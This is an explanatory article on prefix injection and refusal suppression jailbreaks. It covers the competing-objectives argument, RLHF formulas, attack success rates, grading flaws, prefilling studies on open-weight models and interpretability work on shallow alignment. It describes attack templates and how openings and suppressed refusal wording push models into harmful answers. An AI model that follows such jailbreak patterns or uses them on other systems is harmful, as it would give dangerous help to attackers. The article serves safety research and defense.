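# Prefix injection and refusal suppression as ways of jailbreaking language models

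## The two attacks and the explanation offered for them

Prefix injection and refusal suppression are two techniques for jailbreaking a language model, or getting it to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Both use only ordinary sentences typed into a chat window. In prefix injection, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a given agreeable phrase. In refusal suppression, the user tells the model not to use the wording it would normally use to refuse. In both cases, the user states the harmful request openly, without arguing for it, and adds only instructions about the form of the answer.

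The names "prefix injection" and "refusal suppression" come from *Jailbroken*, a paper Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. Jailbreaks, many of them elaborate role-play scripts, had circulated on social media since the release of ChatGPT, but there was no systematic account of why they worked. *Jailbroken* offered two hypotheses. The first, competing objectives, is that models are trained to meet several goals, and a prompt can set the other goals against safety. The second, mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model's abilities do. Wei and colleagues built the two attacks to illustrate competing objectives and tried them on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Testing whether the attacks work is easier than testing whether competing objectives explain why they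 work, and that explanation depends on how developers train chat models.

### How a chat model is made

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. If $x$ is the user's message and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

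$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the reply already written. Nothing in the formula records why the earlier tokens are there. A phrase that the user dictated shapes what follows in the same way as a phrase the model would have produced unprompted.

The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of internet text, which makes it good at continuing documents but poor at answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt is an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. A pretrained Llama model supplies the name and then runs on into loosely related web clutter, while a model with further training supplies the name, adds one sentence about his terms in office, and stops.

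That further training starts with instruction training, in which the model imitates written examples of good replies. Reinforcement learning usually follows. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example replies and ranked sets of four to nine model outputs for the same prompt. The developers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, then trained the language model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. Safety training uses much the same methods, but the prompts are harmful requests and the rewarded replies are refusals.

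A model that chases reward without restraint can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers charge it for drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

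Here $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts from $D$ and replies from the model, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's own replies. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours replies that were unlikely under the old one. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point to increase its reward.

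Wei and colleagues describe this penalty as measuring distance from the base model, but in InstructGPT the reference was the model after instruction training. Ouyang and colleagues added a separate term, $\gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}[\log \pi_\theta(x)]$, which rewards the model for still assigning high probability to pretraining documents $x$, weighted by $\gamma$. The objective therefore encourages the model both to keep predicting internet text well and to stay close to the instruction-trained model.

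### What the attacker types

A prefix injection is a message of the form "Start your response with [agreeable phrase]. [Request]." The phrase looks innocuous on its own and reads like the opening of a helpful answer. The attacker chooses it so that a refusal would be an odd way to continue. In the published version, the instruction appears both before and after the request.

A refusal suppression prompt has the form "Answer the following under these rules: [rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal]. [Request]." The rules may exclude apologies, disclaimers and words typical of refusals. These rules can work because refusals are worded so uniformly. A figure in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the released model's replies to seven harmful prompts, and six of the replies open with an apology.

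Prefix injection specifies only how the reply begins, while refusal suppression rules out the usual ways of declining. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists both in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, along with two related attacks. Style injection requires a writing style in which professionally worded refusals are unlikely, and role-play gives the model a persona that conflicts with its safety training.

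Prefilling is easy to confuse with prefix injection. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first tokens of the model's reply, and the model can only continue from them. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defending open models, describes the result as a state in which the model appears to have agreed already. In prefix injection, the model still has to produce the phrase itself and may decline at the first token. Prefilling also requires access that Wei and colleagues did not give their attacker, who has only a chat window and cannot see the weights, change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or edit the message history. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can prefill its replies, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) noted that Anthropic then offered prefilling to customers as a way of steering Claude.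 The literature doesn't use the two names consistently. In a section headed "Prefix Injection", *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026) reports experiments in which the experimenters force the first tokens themselves, which is prefilling.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads on another person's behalf, such as a web page or a document, and the user is often the victim. Willison (2024), a programmer, complained of constantly seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Research papers do this too. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), for example, calls refusal suppression "a form of prompt injection". NIST reserves "indirect prompt injection" for the hidden kind, but it uses "direct prompt injection" for instructions that a user adds to those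 of the application's designer, a category that overlaps with jailbreaking.

### The competing-objectives argument

Wei and colleagues do not set their reasoning out in numbered steps, but it comes apart into four premises:

1. Conflict premise: developers train a model on several objectives, and these can conflict.
2. Obedience premise: the model follows a harmless-looking instruction about form, because training penalized it for refusing such instructions.
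3. Continuation premise: after an agreeable opening, a refusal is improbable in pretraining text, so the model tends to carry on.
4. Scale premise: the conflict lies in the training objective, so making models larger will not remove it.

The premise that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict has the best support, since developers reported the conflict themselves. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes models trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, which greatly limited their usefulness. The developers partly fixed this by raising the share of helpfulness prompts. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI faced the same conflict over potentially harmful requests. They prioritized helpfulness in training and asked their labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

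Developers' efforts to reduce needless refusals are evidence for the obedience premise. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the company's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful inputs. The new training aimed partly to produce an assistant that is never evasive and explains its objections when it declines. Training also makes models better at obeying rules about form. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did.

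An instruction to open with a cheerful phrase is harmless by itself, but the attacker always sends it with a harmful request. The explanation therefore works only if the model treats the two separately. If training taught a model to judge the message as a whole, the penalty for refusing harmless instructions would no longer push it towards compliance, because the whole message is not harmless.

The continuation premise is a claim about text. Someone who writes "certainly, the steps are as follows" rarely goes on to decline, so a model fitted to human writing gives such a turn little probability. The training objective shows why safety training might fail to overcome this. Rafailov and colleagues show that the model which maximizes the objective has a simple form: its probability for a reply is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Now take two replies with the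 same agreeable opening, one that turns back and refuses ($y_R$) and one that complies ($y_C$). Writing $\pi^*$ for the optimal model, the odds between them are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_R \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_C \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_R \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_C \mid x)} \times e^{\,(r(x,y_R) - r(x,y_C))/\beta}$$

The first factor reflects how the reference model tends to respond, and the second reflects the effect of the reward. Safety training can multiply the odds of a refusal by a large number and still leave a refusal unlikely, if the attacker finds an opening after which the reference model almost never refuses. No real training run reaches this optimum exactly, and the reward model may misjudge unusual prompts, so the formula shows how the conflict could arise but not that it explains any particular jailbreak. Some later evidence is consistent with this explanation. *Breaking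 Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefilling, compared a safety-trained model with a base model and concluded that the influence of a planted opening is a general property of next-token prediction.

The two attacks depend on these premises to different degrees. Prefix injection depends fully on both obedience and continuation. If the model ignores the instruction, it never writes the phrase, and if it could easily refuse after writing the phrase, the attacker would gain nothing. Refusal suppression depends mainly on obedience. The instruction lowers the probability of the tokens that start typical refusals, which leaves an answer as the most likely output. Continuation helps only once the answer is under way, by making an abrupt reversal unlikely. Wei and colleagues say they included refusal suppression to show that instruction following can play the primary role.

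The premise about scale is the boldest and the least secure. Wei and colleagues write that the root cause is "likely the optimization objective rather than the dataset or model size", and they note that the same attack principles worked on both GPT-3 and GPT-4, although individual prompts needed changes. Nothing in the objective shrinks the conflict as the model grows. But $\beta$ and the reward are choices, so a developer can weaken the KL penalty, or reward refusals that come after an agreeable opening, without leaving this framework. The argument is therefore a reason not to rely on scale alone, which is how the paper words its conclusion, but it doesn't settle how far better safety training could go. Wei and colleagues suspected that a full solution might require bringing human values into pretraining. Training has also changed since 2022. Lambert describes recipes with many more stages,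 including some that reward correct answers to checkable problems and others that merge several specialist models into one, though the KL penalty remains the most common way to restrain the stages that use reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much effect a single instruction can have. Suppose a model receives a harmful request with no attack attached, and the tokens that open a refusal hold 97% of the probability for the first position in the reply. This split is plausible, since Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies began with one of two stock phrases.

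Suppose the user now adds a refusal-suppression instruction that divides the weight of every refusal opening by 100 and leaves the other tokens' weights unchanged. The refusal openings then have a total weight of 0.97 ÷ 100 = 0.0097, and the other tokens still have 0.03. Probabilities must add up to one, so each weight is divided by the new total, 0.0397. This gives the refusal openings a probability of about 24% and the other tokens about 76%, up from 3% before the instruction.

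A weaker instruction that divided the refusal weights by 10 instead of 100 would leave refusals with about 76% of the probability, so the attack would usually fail.

The remaining replies can still turn into refusals after they begin. Assume that every opening outside the refusal group starts an answer, that the reference model would turn such an answer into a refusal once in 1,000 replies, and that safety training multiplies those odds by 50. The model then turns about 5% of these answers into refusals. Adding those late refusals to the early ones gives a total of roughly 28%, so the model answers the other 72% of the time. In this example, safety training makes a late refusal nearly fifty times as likely but has little effect on the total.

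### Mismatched generalization

The rival hypothesis is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in areas where nobody has taught it to refuse. An attacker who moves a request into such an area gets an answer because the request doesn't trigger a refusal, even if the model's objectives don't conflict.

Wei and colleagues illustrate this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn it from internet text during pretraining and can follow instructions written in it, while safety training probably includes few or no harmful requests in that form. Ciphers, rare languages and unusual output formats can be exploited in a similar way. Scale may make the problem worse. The attack failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not follow Base64 instructions at all, but the more capable GPT-4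 followed them with fewer safeguards than in plain English.

The same hypothesis might also account for prefix injection and refusal suppression. A harmful request wrapped in strict rules about wording is itself an unusual input, and safety training may have included few examples of it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies a version of this idea to compound attacks. It hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because the combination falls outside what safety training covered. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models to settle the question because OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights and training data private. Their paper concedes that its confirmation of both hypotheses is indirect.

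The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the attacks work only because the input is unfamiliar, any equally odd instruction about form should work about as well as an agreeable opening, and adding examples of the attacks to safety training should stop them. If they work because of competing objectives, the content of the instruction should matter. A neutral opening should achieve little, since a refusal can follow it naturally, and rules that invite an apology should achieve nothing. Wei and colleagues ran controls of this kind. Extra training examples should help under competing objectives too, but only as far as they outweigh the model's tendency to obey the instruction and continue from the opening, and an attacker could respond with a stronger opening. Qi and colleagues later proposed shallow safety alignment as a further reason why openings are so effective, meaning that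 safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of its reply.

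## How often the attacks succeed

When Wei and colleagues tested the two attacks in spring 2023, prefix injection got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 22% of requests and refusal suppression on 25%. On Claude v1.3, the figures were 0% and 16%. This share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds is called the attack success rate. It depends on how researchers judge the replies and how many attempts they allow. Later studies differ greatly on both, so an attack with a 90% success rate in one paper may be weaker than an attack with a 30% rate in another.

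### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues took 32 requests from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Sixteen were the harmful examples in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and the researchers adapted the other sixteen from Anthropic's transcripts. The developers had used examples like these to inform safety training, so the set was hard for an attacker. The researchers sent each request in 30 versions, including the plain request, and collected one reply to each. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to 0, so that it always chose the most probable token.

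The researchers labelled every reply by hand. A reply counted as a success for the attacker if it was harmful and on topic, and as a failure if the model refused. They marked anything else, such as a garbled answer, as unclear. They did not grade the replies for accuracy or usefulness. The table converts the main results to counts out of 32.

| What the user sent | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
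|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1 (3%) | 0 | 1 (3%) |
| Prefix injection | 7 (22%) | 0 | 9 (28%) |
| Prefix injection with a neutral greeting | 2 (6%) | 0 | 1 (3%) |
| Refusal suppression | 8 (25%) | 5 (16%) | 9 (28%) |
| Refusal suppression with inverted rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules about writing style only | 7 (22%) | 8 (25%) | 22 (69%) |
| Base64 encoding | 11 (34%) | 12 (38%) | 1 (3%) |
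| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 | 18 (56%) | 21 (66%) | 0 |

The experiment used only 32 requests, so it can detect large differences but not small ones. Eight successes out of 32 are compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 42%, and Claude's zero successes with prefix injection are compatible with a true rate as high as 11%. These ranges assume that the requests were a random sample of harmful requests, which they were not.

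Two of the rows are controls, which test whether the content of the instruction matters, as the competing-objectives hypothesis predicts. For refusal suppression, Wei and colleagues inverted the rules so that they invited apologies and disclaimers. GPT-4 complied with eight requests under the original rules and none under the inverted ones. If inverting the rules had made no difference, each of those eight requests would have been equally likely to succeed under either version, and the chance that all eight succeeded under the same version would have been only 1 in 128. This is strong evidence that the content of the rules matters.

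The evidence for prefix injection is weaker. Replacing the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting cut the number of requests that succeeded against GPT-4 from seven to two. Chance would produce a gap that large 6% to 18% of the time, depending on how many requests succeeded under both openings. The difference was clearer for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the number fell from nine to one. Chance would produce that gap at most about 2% of the time.

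Both controls change more than one thing. The inverted rules actively encourage a refusal, and the greeting is much shorter and plainer than the theatrical opening it replaced. The results for style rules are harder to explain by competing objectives. These rules had the same format as refusal suppression but restricted only things like punctuation and word length. They did about as well as refusal suppression on GPT-4, slightly better on Claude and far better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wei and colleagues attribute this to competing objectives too, but mismatched generalization would also predict it, since odd rules make a request unfamiliar whether or not they concern refusals. The inverted rules were just as odd and achieved nothing, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out that it contributes.

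Prefix injection never worked on Claude v1.3, although the model could interpret the instruction, since it answered a harmless question correctly under the same prompt. Anthropic seems to have trained the model to refuse harmful role play, and almost all the role-play attacks in the experiment failed on it. That training may also have covered prefix injection, because the injected opening was written in the voice of a gleeful villain. Wei and colleagues could have tested this explanation with a plainer agreeable opening, but they did not try one on Claude.

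### Combining attacks

Adding Base64 to the two attacks raised the success rate to 56% on GPT-4 and 66% on Claude. Base64 by itself reached 34% and 38%, more than either attack alone, so the combined rates can't be credited to prefix injection and refusal suppression. The experiment didn't include the two attacks together in plain English, so there is no way to tell how much they contributed.

If an attacker had tried the three attacks separately on GPT-4, and each succeeded independently of the others, at least one would have worked on roughly 61% of requests, slightly more than the 56% that the combined prompt achieved. The same calculation for Claude gives 47%, well below the observed 66%, so combining the attacks may have helped there. The combined prompt was useless on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not read Base64, and Wei and colleagues marked all 32 replies as unclear.

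Larger combinations succeeded more often. With style injection added, the rates were 69% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. A version that also asked for the content of a particular kind of website, with further constraints on format, reached 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude. Wei and colleagues then tried their three strongest attacks on 317 new requests generated by GPT-4, none of which either model would answer without an attack. The largest combination succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. They did not try prefix injection or refusal suppression alone on this larger set.

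*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* offers later but weak evidence that combining attacks helps. Researchers at Aladdin Security tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which anyone can download and run. They combined three elements of prompt design, none of which was prefix injection or refusal suppression. The paper reports that the success rate rose from 14.3% with one element to 71.4% with all three. These rates represent one and five of seven categories of harm, although the researchers had prepared 70 prompts. One pair of elements did as well as all three, and the paper gives results for only one element on its own, so it doesn't establish that the model resisted each element individually.

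### What counts as a success

A model can fail to refuse and still give the attacker nothing of use. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a benchmark to separate the two. It contains 313 harmful requests and an automated grader, a language model that first decides whether a reply is a refusal and then rates how specific and how convincing it is. The ratings run from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the final score is

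$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does a willing reply with no specific or convincing content.

To check the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate model replies and compared their ratings with the scores from the grader and several older methods. The simplest older method, string matching, searches a reply for typical refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. On a scale from 0 to 1, string matching overrated replies by 0.48 on average, while the new grader overrated them by 0.01. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, string matching also tended to rank the less useful attacks higher. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the new grader.

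Souly and colleagues ran 37 attacks, including prefix injection and refusal suppression, on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B. Most scored well below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced them. The most effective attacks used a second language model to rewrite the request, either by trial and error or by adding persuasive arguments. An attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models.

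Better grading only partly explains the lower scores. The first version of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that developers may have trained newer models against known attacks. One popular role-play prompt scored above 0.5 on GPT-3.5 Turbo but 0 on a later release of the same model. The 2023 success rates therefore may not hold for later models.

The same version found that older graders often gave credit to enthusiastic but uninformative replies, and that such replies were common with variants of prefix injection. In an example from the published paper, the reply begins with the dictated opening and then only repeats the user's request in fragments. Two older graders scored it as fully jailbroken, and the new grader gave it 0.

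Prefix injection can still improve the quality of a model's answers as well as its willingness to give them. In a short example in the StrongREJECT documentation, adding an instruction to open with an agreeable sentence raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score from 0.17 to 0.45. In a second example, with 20 biology questions and a different grader, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.09 to 0.18. These examples are software demonstrations rather than controlled studies, and neither includes a neutral opening for comparison.

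Souly and colleagues also suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. To test this, they applied the 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, so that any change in score would come from the quality of its answers. They also gave GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice questions with the attacks applied. In both experiments, the attacks that best overcame refusals tended to produce worse answers. However, the researchers measured how well each attack overcame refusals by string matching. An attack that produced gibberish would score very well on that measure but badly on quality, which may account for part of the pattern.

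Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that graders can disagree widely about how often an attack succeeds. They tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests each. Translating the requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) by keyword matching (also called string matching), but in only four (2.7%) by a stricter grader that followed the StrongREJECT criteria. The attack ranked first of the eight by keyword matching and last by the stricter grader. When the researchers read 50 of the replies from one model, they found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English, which is plainly not a successful jailbreak. They did not check the stricter grader against human labels, so the 2.7% may not be exact.

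Keyword matching is an unsound way to grade refusal suppression, because the attacker forbids the usual wording of a refusal and the grader looks for that same wording. Neither paper discusses this problem, but it follows from how the attack and the grader work. If the model obeys the attacker's rules but declines in other words, the grader will record a success. Wei and colleagues print one such reply, in which GPT-4 follows the rules, describes its purpose as an assistant, and gives the user nothing. They read it for content and labelled it a refusal, but a grader that searched only for apologies and stock phrases of inability would have missed it. When there is no attack, keyword matching can also count a harmful answer as a refusal because it includes an apology. Both errors make refusal suppression look more effective than it is, the first by raising the success rate with the attack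 and the second by lowering the rate without it.

The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With a single reply to each request, no grader found a success. With 100 replies to each at a temperature of 0.8, the stricter grader found at least one success for half the requests, while one of the researchers, reading informally, put the figure at about 42%. An attack tested with many attempts therefore needs a baseline with the same number of attempts.

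### Prefilling open-weight models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), the largest study of prefilling, includes such a baseline. The researchers, from the non-profit institute FAR.AI, tested 50 open-weight models on 179 requests, many of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used 23 strategies for writing the start of a reply, with five variants of each. A strategy succeeded on a request if any of its variants did, and a reply counted only if two automated graders both judged it seriously harmful. For the baseline, the researchers sent each request 115 times without prefilling, once for every variant.

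On most of the largest recent models, the best single strategy succeeded on between 74% and more than 90% of requests. For nearly all of them, at least one of the 23 strategies succeeded on close to 100% of requests. The most resistant was Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer. The best general strategy succeeded on only about 32% of requests with this model, but an opening designed for it succeeded on 55%, and at least one strategy in the full set succeeded on 75%.

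Some of these successes would have occurred without prefilling. DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese reasoning model, gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the plain requests when the researchers sent each one 115 times, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points. Its effect was much larger on models that usually refused. Prefilling raised the rate from 24% to 90% for the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and from 66% to 98% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

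For reasoning models, the rates also depend on which part of the output counts. Several models wrote detailed harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these as successes, which makes sense when the attacker runs the model and can read everything it writes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resisted much better when the researchers prefilled its reasoning, giving harmful replies to 25% of requests even when a request counted as a success if any strategy worked. The rate rose to at least 99% when they bypassed the reasoning stage and prefilled the answer itself, but this also reduced the model's accuracy on a mathematics test, normally 96%, by between 10 and 54 percentage points under almost every strategy.

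Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family they were more vulnerable. This fits Wei and colleagues' claim that scale alone will not remove the problem, although their claim was about attacks typed into a chat window.

The wording of the opening made a large difference. Across six of the largest model configurations, a generic offer to help succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests, even with five variants to choose from. An offer that named the harmful task succeeded on 47.1%, and the best strategy, which imitated a message from the system running the model, succeeded on 73.7%. The result for the generic offer fits poorly with the continuation premise, the idea that a refusal becomes improbable once a reply has opened agreeably. Even with the agreeable phrase in place, the models did not go on to give a seriously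 harmful answer to most requests.

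## Why the first words of a reply matter so much

Wei and colleagues inferred competing objectives from the behaviour of models they could not inspect. Since 2024, researchers using open-weight models have measured which parts of a reply safety training changes, and have altered models' internal calculations as they write. Most of this work supports the continuation premise, that a model is unlikely to refuse once its reply has opened agreeably. There is less evidence on why a model would obey an instruction to open that way. Researchers have also proposed a rival explanation, that safety training rarely includes refusals that begin partway through a reply.

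### Shallow safety alignment

Qi and colleagues, who introduced the idea of shallow safety alignment in 2024, measured how far into a reply the effects of safety training reach. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then fed each request, with the answer up to position $k$, to a chat model and to the pretrained model behind it, and compared the two models' probabilities for the next token:

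$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big]$$

This is the KL divergence from the training objective, applied to one token at a time. The dot stands for every possible next token. A value near zero means the chat model would continue the harmful answer much as the pretrained model would. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

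In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones, so training changed the later tokens too, but by less. The measure reflects everything the developer did after pretraining, including instruction training, so it can't isolate the effect of safety training.

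Qi and colleagues also tested how much a refusal opening achieves by itself. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Prefilling its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate to 2.1%, and four other refusal openings lowered it to between 5.4% and 16.4%. For Gemma, the best opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to start a refusal, since it already learned how to finish one in pretraining. This may also help explain why refusal suppression works, since its rules forbid those stock openings.

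Prefilling the start of a harmful answer can make a safety-trained model less safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers without prefilling, but the rate rose to 42% when Qi and colleagues prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57% when they prefilled 40.

A model can be safe in ordinary use and still fail in this way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety training has cut the probability of an agreeable opening to 0.001, but a harmful answer still follows such an opening with probability 0.9. The probability of both is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, or less than one reply in 1,000. An attacker who forces the opening removes the first factor, which raises the probability of a harmful answer to 0.9.

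Now suppose further training lowers the second factor, the probability of a harmful answer when the opening is forced, from 0.9 to 0.05. On a plain request, the probability of a harmful answer falls from 0.0009 to 0.00005, a difference that a test of several hundred requests would almost certainly miss. A developer who tests only with plain requests therefore can't determine whether safety training has changed more than the first words of a reply.

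### Inside the model

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a July 2026 study by the independent researcher Alex Kwon, looks for where refusal fails. When Kwon prefilled replies with a short, agreeable opening, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3% in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), from 98% to 24% in the 7-billion version, and from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

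The models' activations, the numbers they compute internally for each token, nonetheless indicated that the requests were harmful. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read these activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe gave an average score of 0.975 to the harmful requests that the smallest model went on to answer, and 0.055 to harmless requests. The attack could not have lowered these scores, because Kwon measured them at the end of the request, before the prefilled words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers better evidence that the signal lasts into the reply. Refusals fell to near zero as the prefilled harmful text grew longer, but a probe could still detect the harm up to 2,500 tokens into the reply.

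Kwon then tried to restore refusals by adding the harm signal to the activations for the reply itself, which in this experiment meant the prefilled opening and the next 18 tokens. Adding it over the first half of the reply raised refusals to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout. Adding it over the second half raised them to only 6%, even at double strength. When Kwon added the signal only to tokens the model had generated, and not to the opening, refusals reached 3% at most. Part of the effect was disruption, since in a related test a random signal of equal strength restored 14% of refusals, compared with 48% for the harm signal.

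The best evidence for the continuation premise comes from base models. Kwon blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, from the early part of the reply to the prefilled opening. In the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, the share of replies with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention to other tokens left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the share fell from 68% to 30%. Neither model had any safety training for the opening to override, so their dependence on it must come from ordinary next-token prediction. In the safety-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, the same intervention raised refusals only from 3% to 24%, so direct attention to the opening can't be the whole mechanism.

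Agreeable wording alone wasn't enough to produce a harmful answer. When Kwon prefilled a cheerful promise to write a poem, the model almost never refused, but it gave no harmful instructions either. The model seems to continue with whatever task the opening describes. This may be why, in experiments by Struppek and colleagues, openings that named the harmful task worked much better than a generic offer of help.

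Most of Kwon's models had fewer than four billion parameters, and Kwon ran the full set of interventions on only two of them. Struppek and colleagues found that larger models were generally no more robust to prefilling, so the attack is less likely to work only because the models are small. But nobody has repeated the internal measurements on a frontier model. Kwon also prefilled every opening, so the study can't show whether a model would write such an opening when a user asked for it.

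Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, tested the same agreeable words in two places. The words never produced a successful attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat when placed at the end of the user's message, but they succeeded on 16%, 26% and 58% of requests in three benchmarks when placed just after it, where the model treats them as the start of its own reply.

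The researchers then examined the model's attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention. Switching off some heads, which they called safety heads, made the attack more successful. Switching off others, which they called continuation heads, made it less successful. On the benchmark where the attack normally succeeded 16% of the time, multiplying the output of one continuation head by five raised the rate to 54%. Doing the same to three safety heads lowered it to 4%.

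Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak arises from a conflict between continuing and refusing. Their experiments show that some attention heads favour continuing and others favour refusing. But a model that had never seen a late refusal in training might have the same split, so the result doesn't show why continuation wins. They also graded the replies with fixed rules and stopped each one after 32 tokens, which is too short to show whether an answer would have been useful.

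The first token can matter even without an attack. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1. Refusal-related activity was partly similar in the two kinds of model while they processed a harmful request, but it dropped sharply in the reasoning models at the first token of the reply.

Nearly all the reasoning models' replies began with a word such as "Okay", including those that ended in a refusal, so an agreeable first word doesn't determine whether a model refuses. The first word does affect how likely a harmful answer is, though. When Yang and colleagues made replies start with a single safety-related word, harmful answers fell from 49% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 37% to 4% in an 8-billion-parameter one. Longer safety phrases were not consistently better.

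### Asking for an opening and setting one

The chance that prefix injection succeeds is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{writes the opening}) \times P(\text{answers} \mid \text{opening})$$

Prefilling makes the first probability 1, so strong results with prefilling are evidence only about the second.

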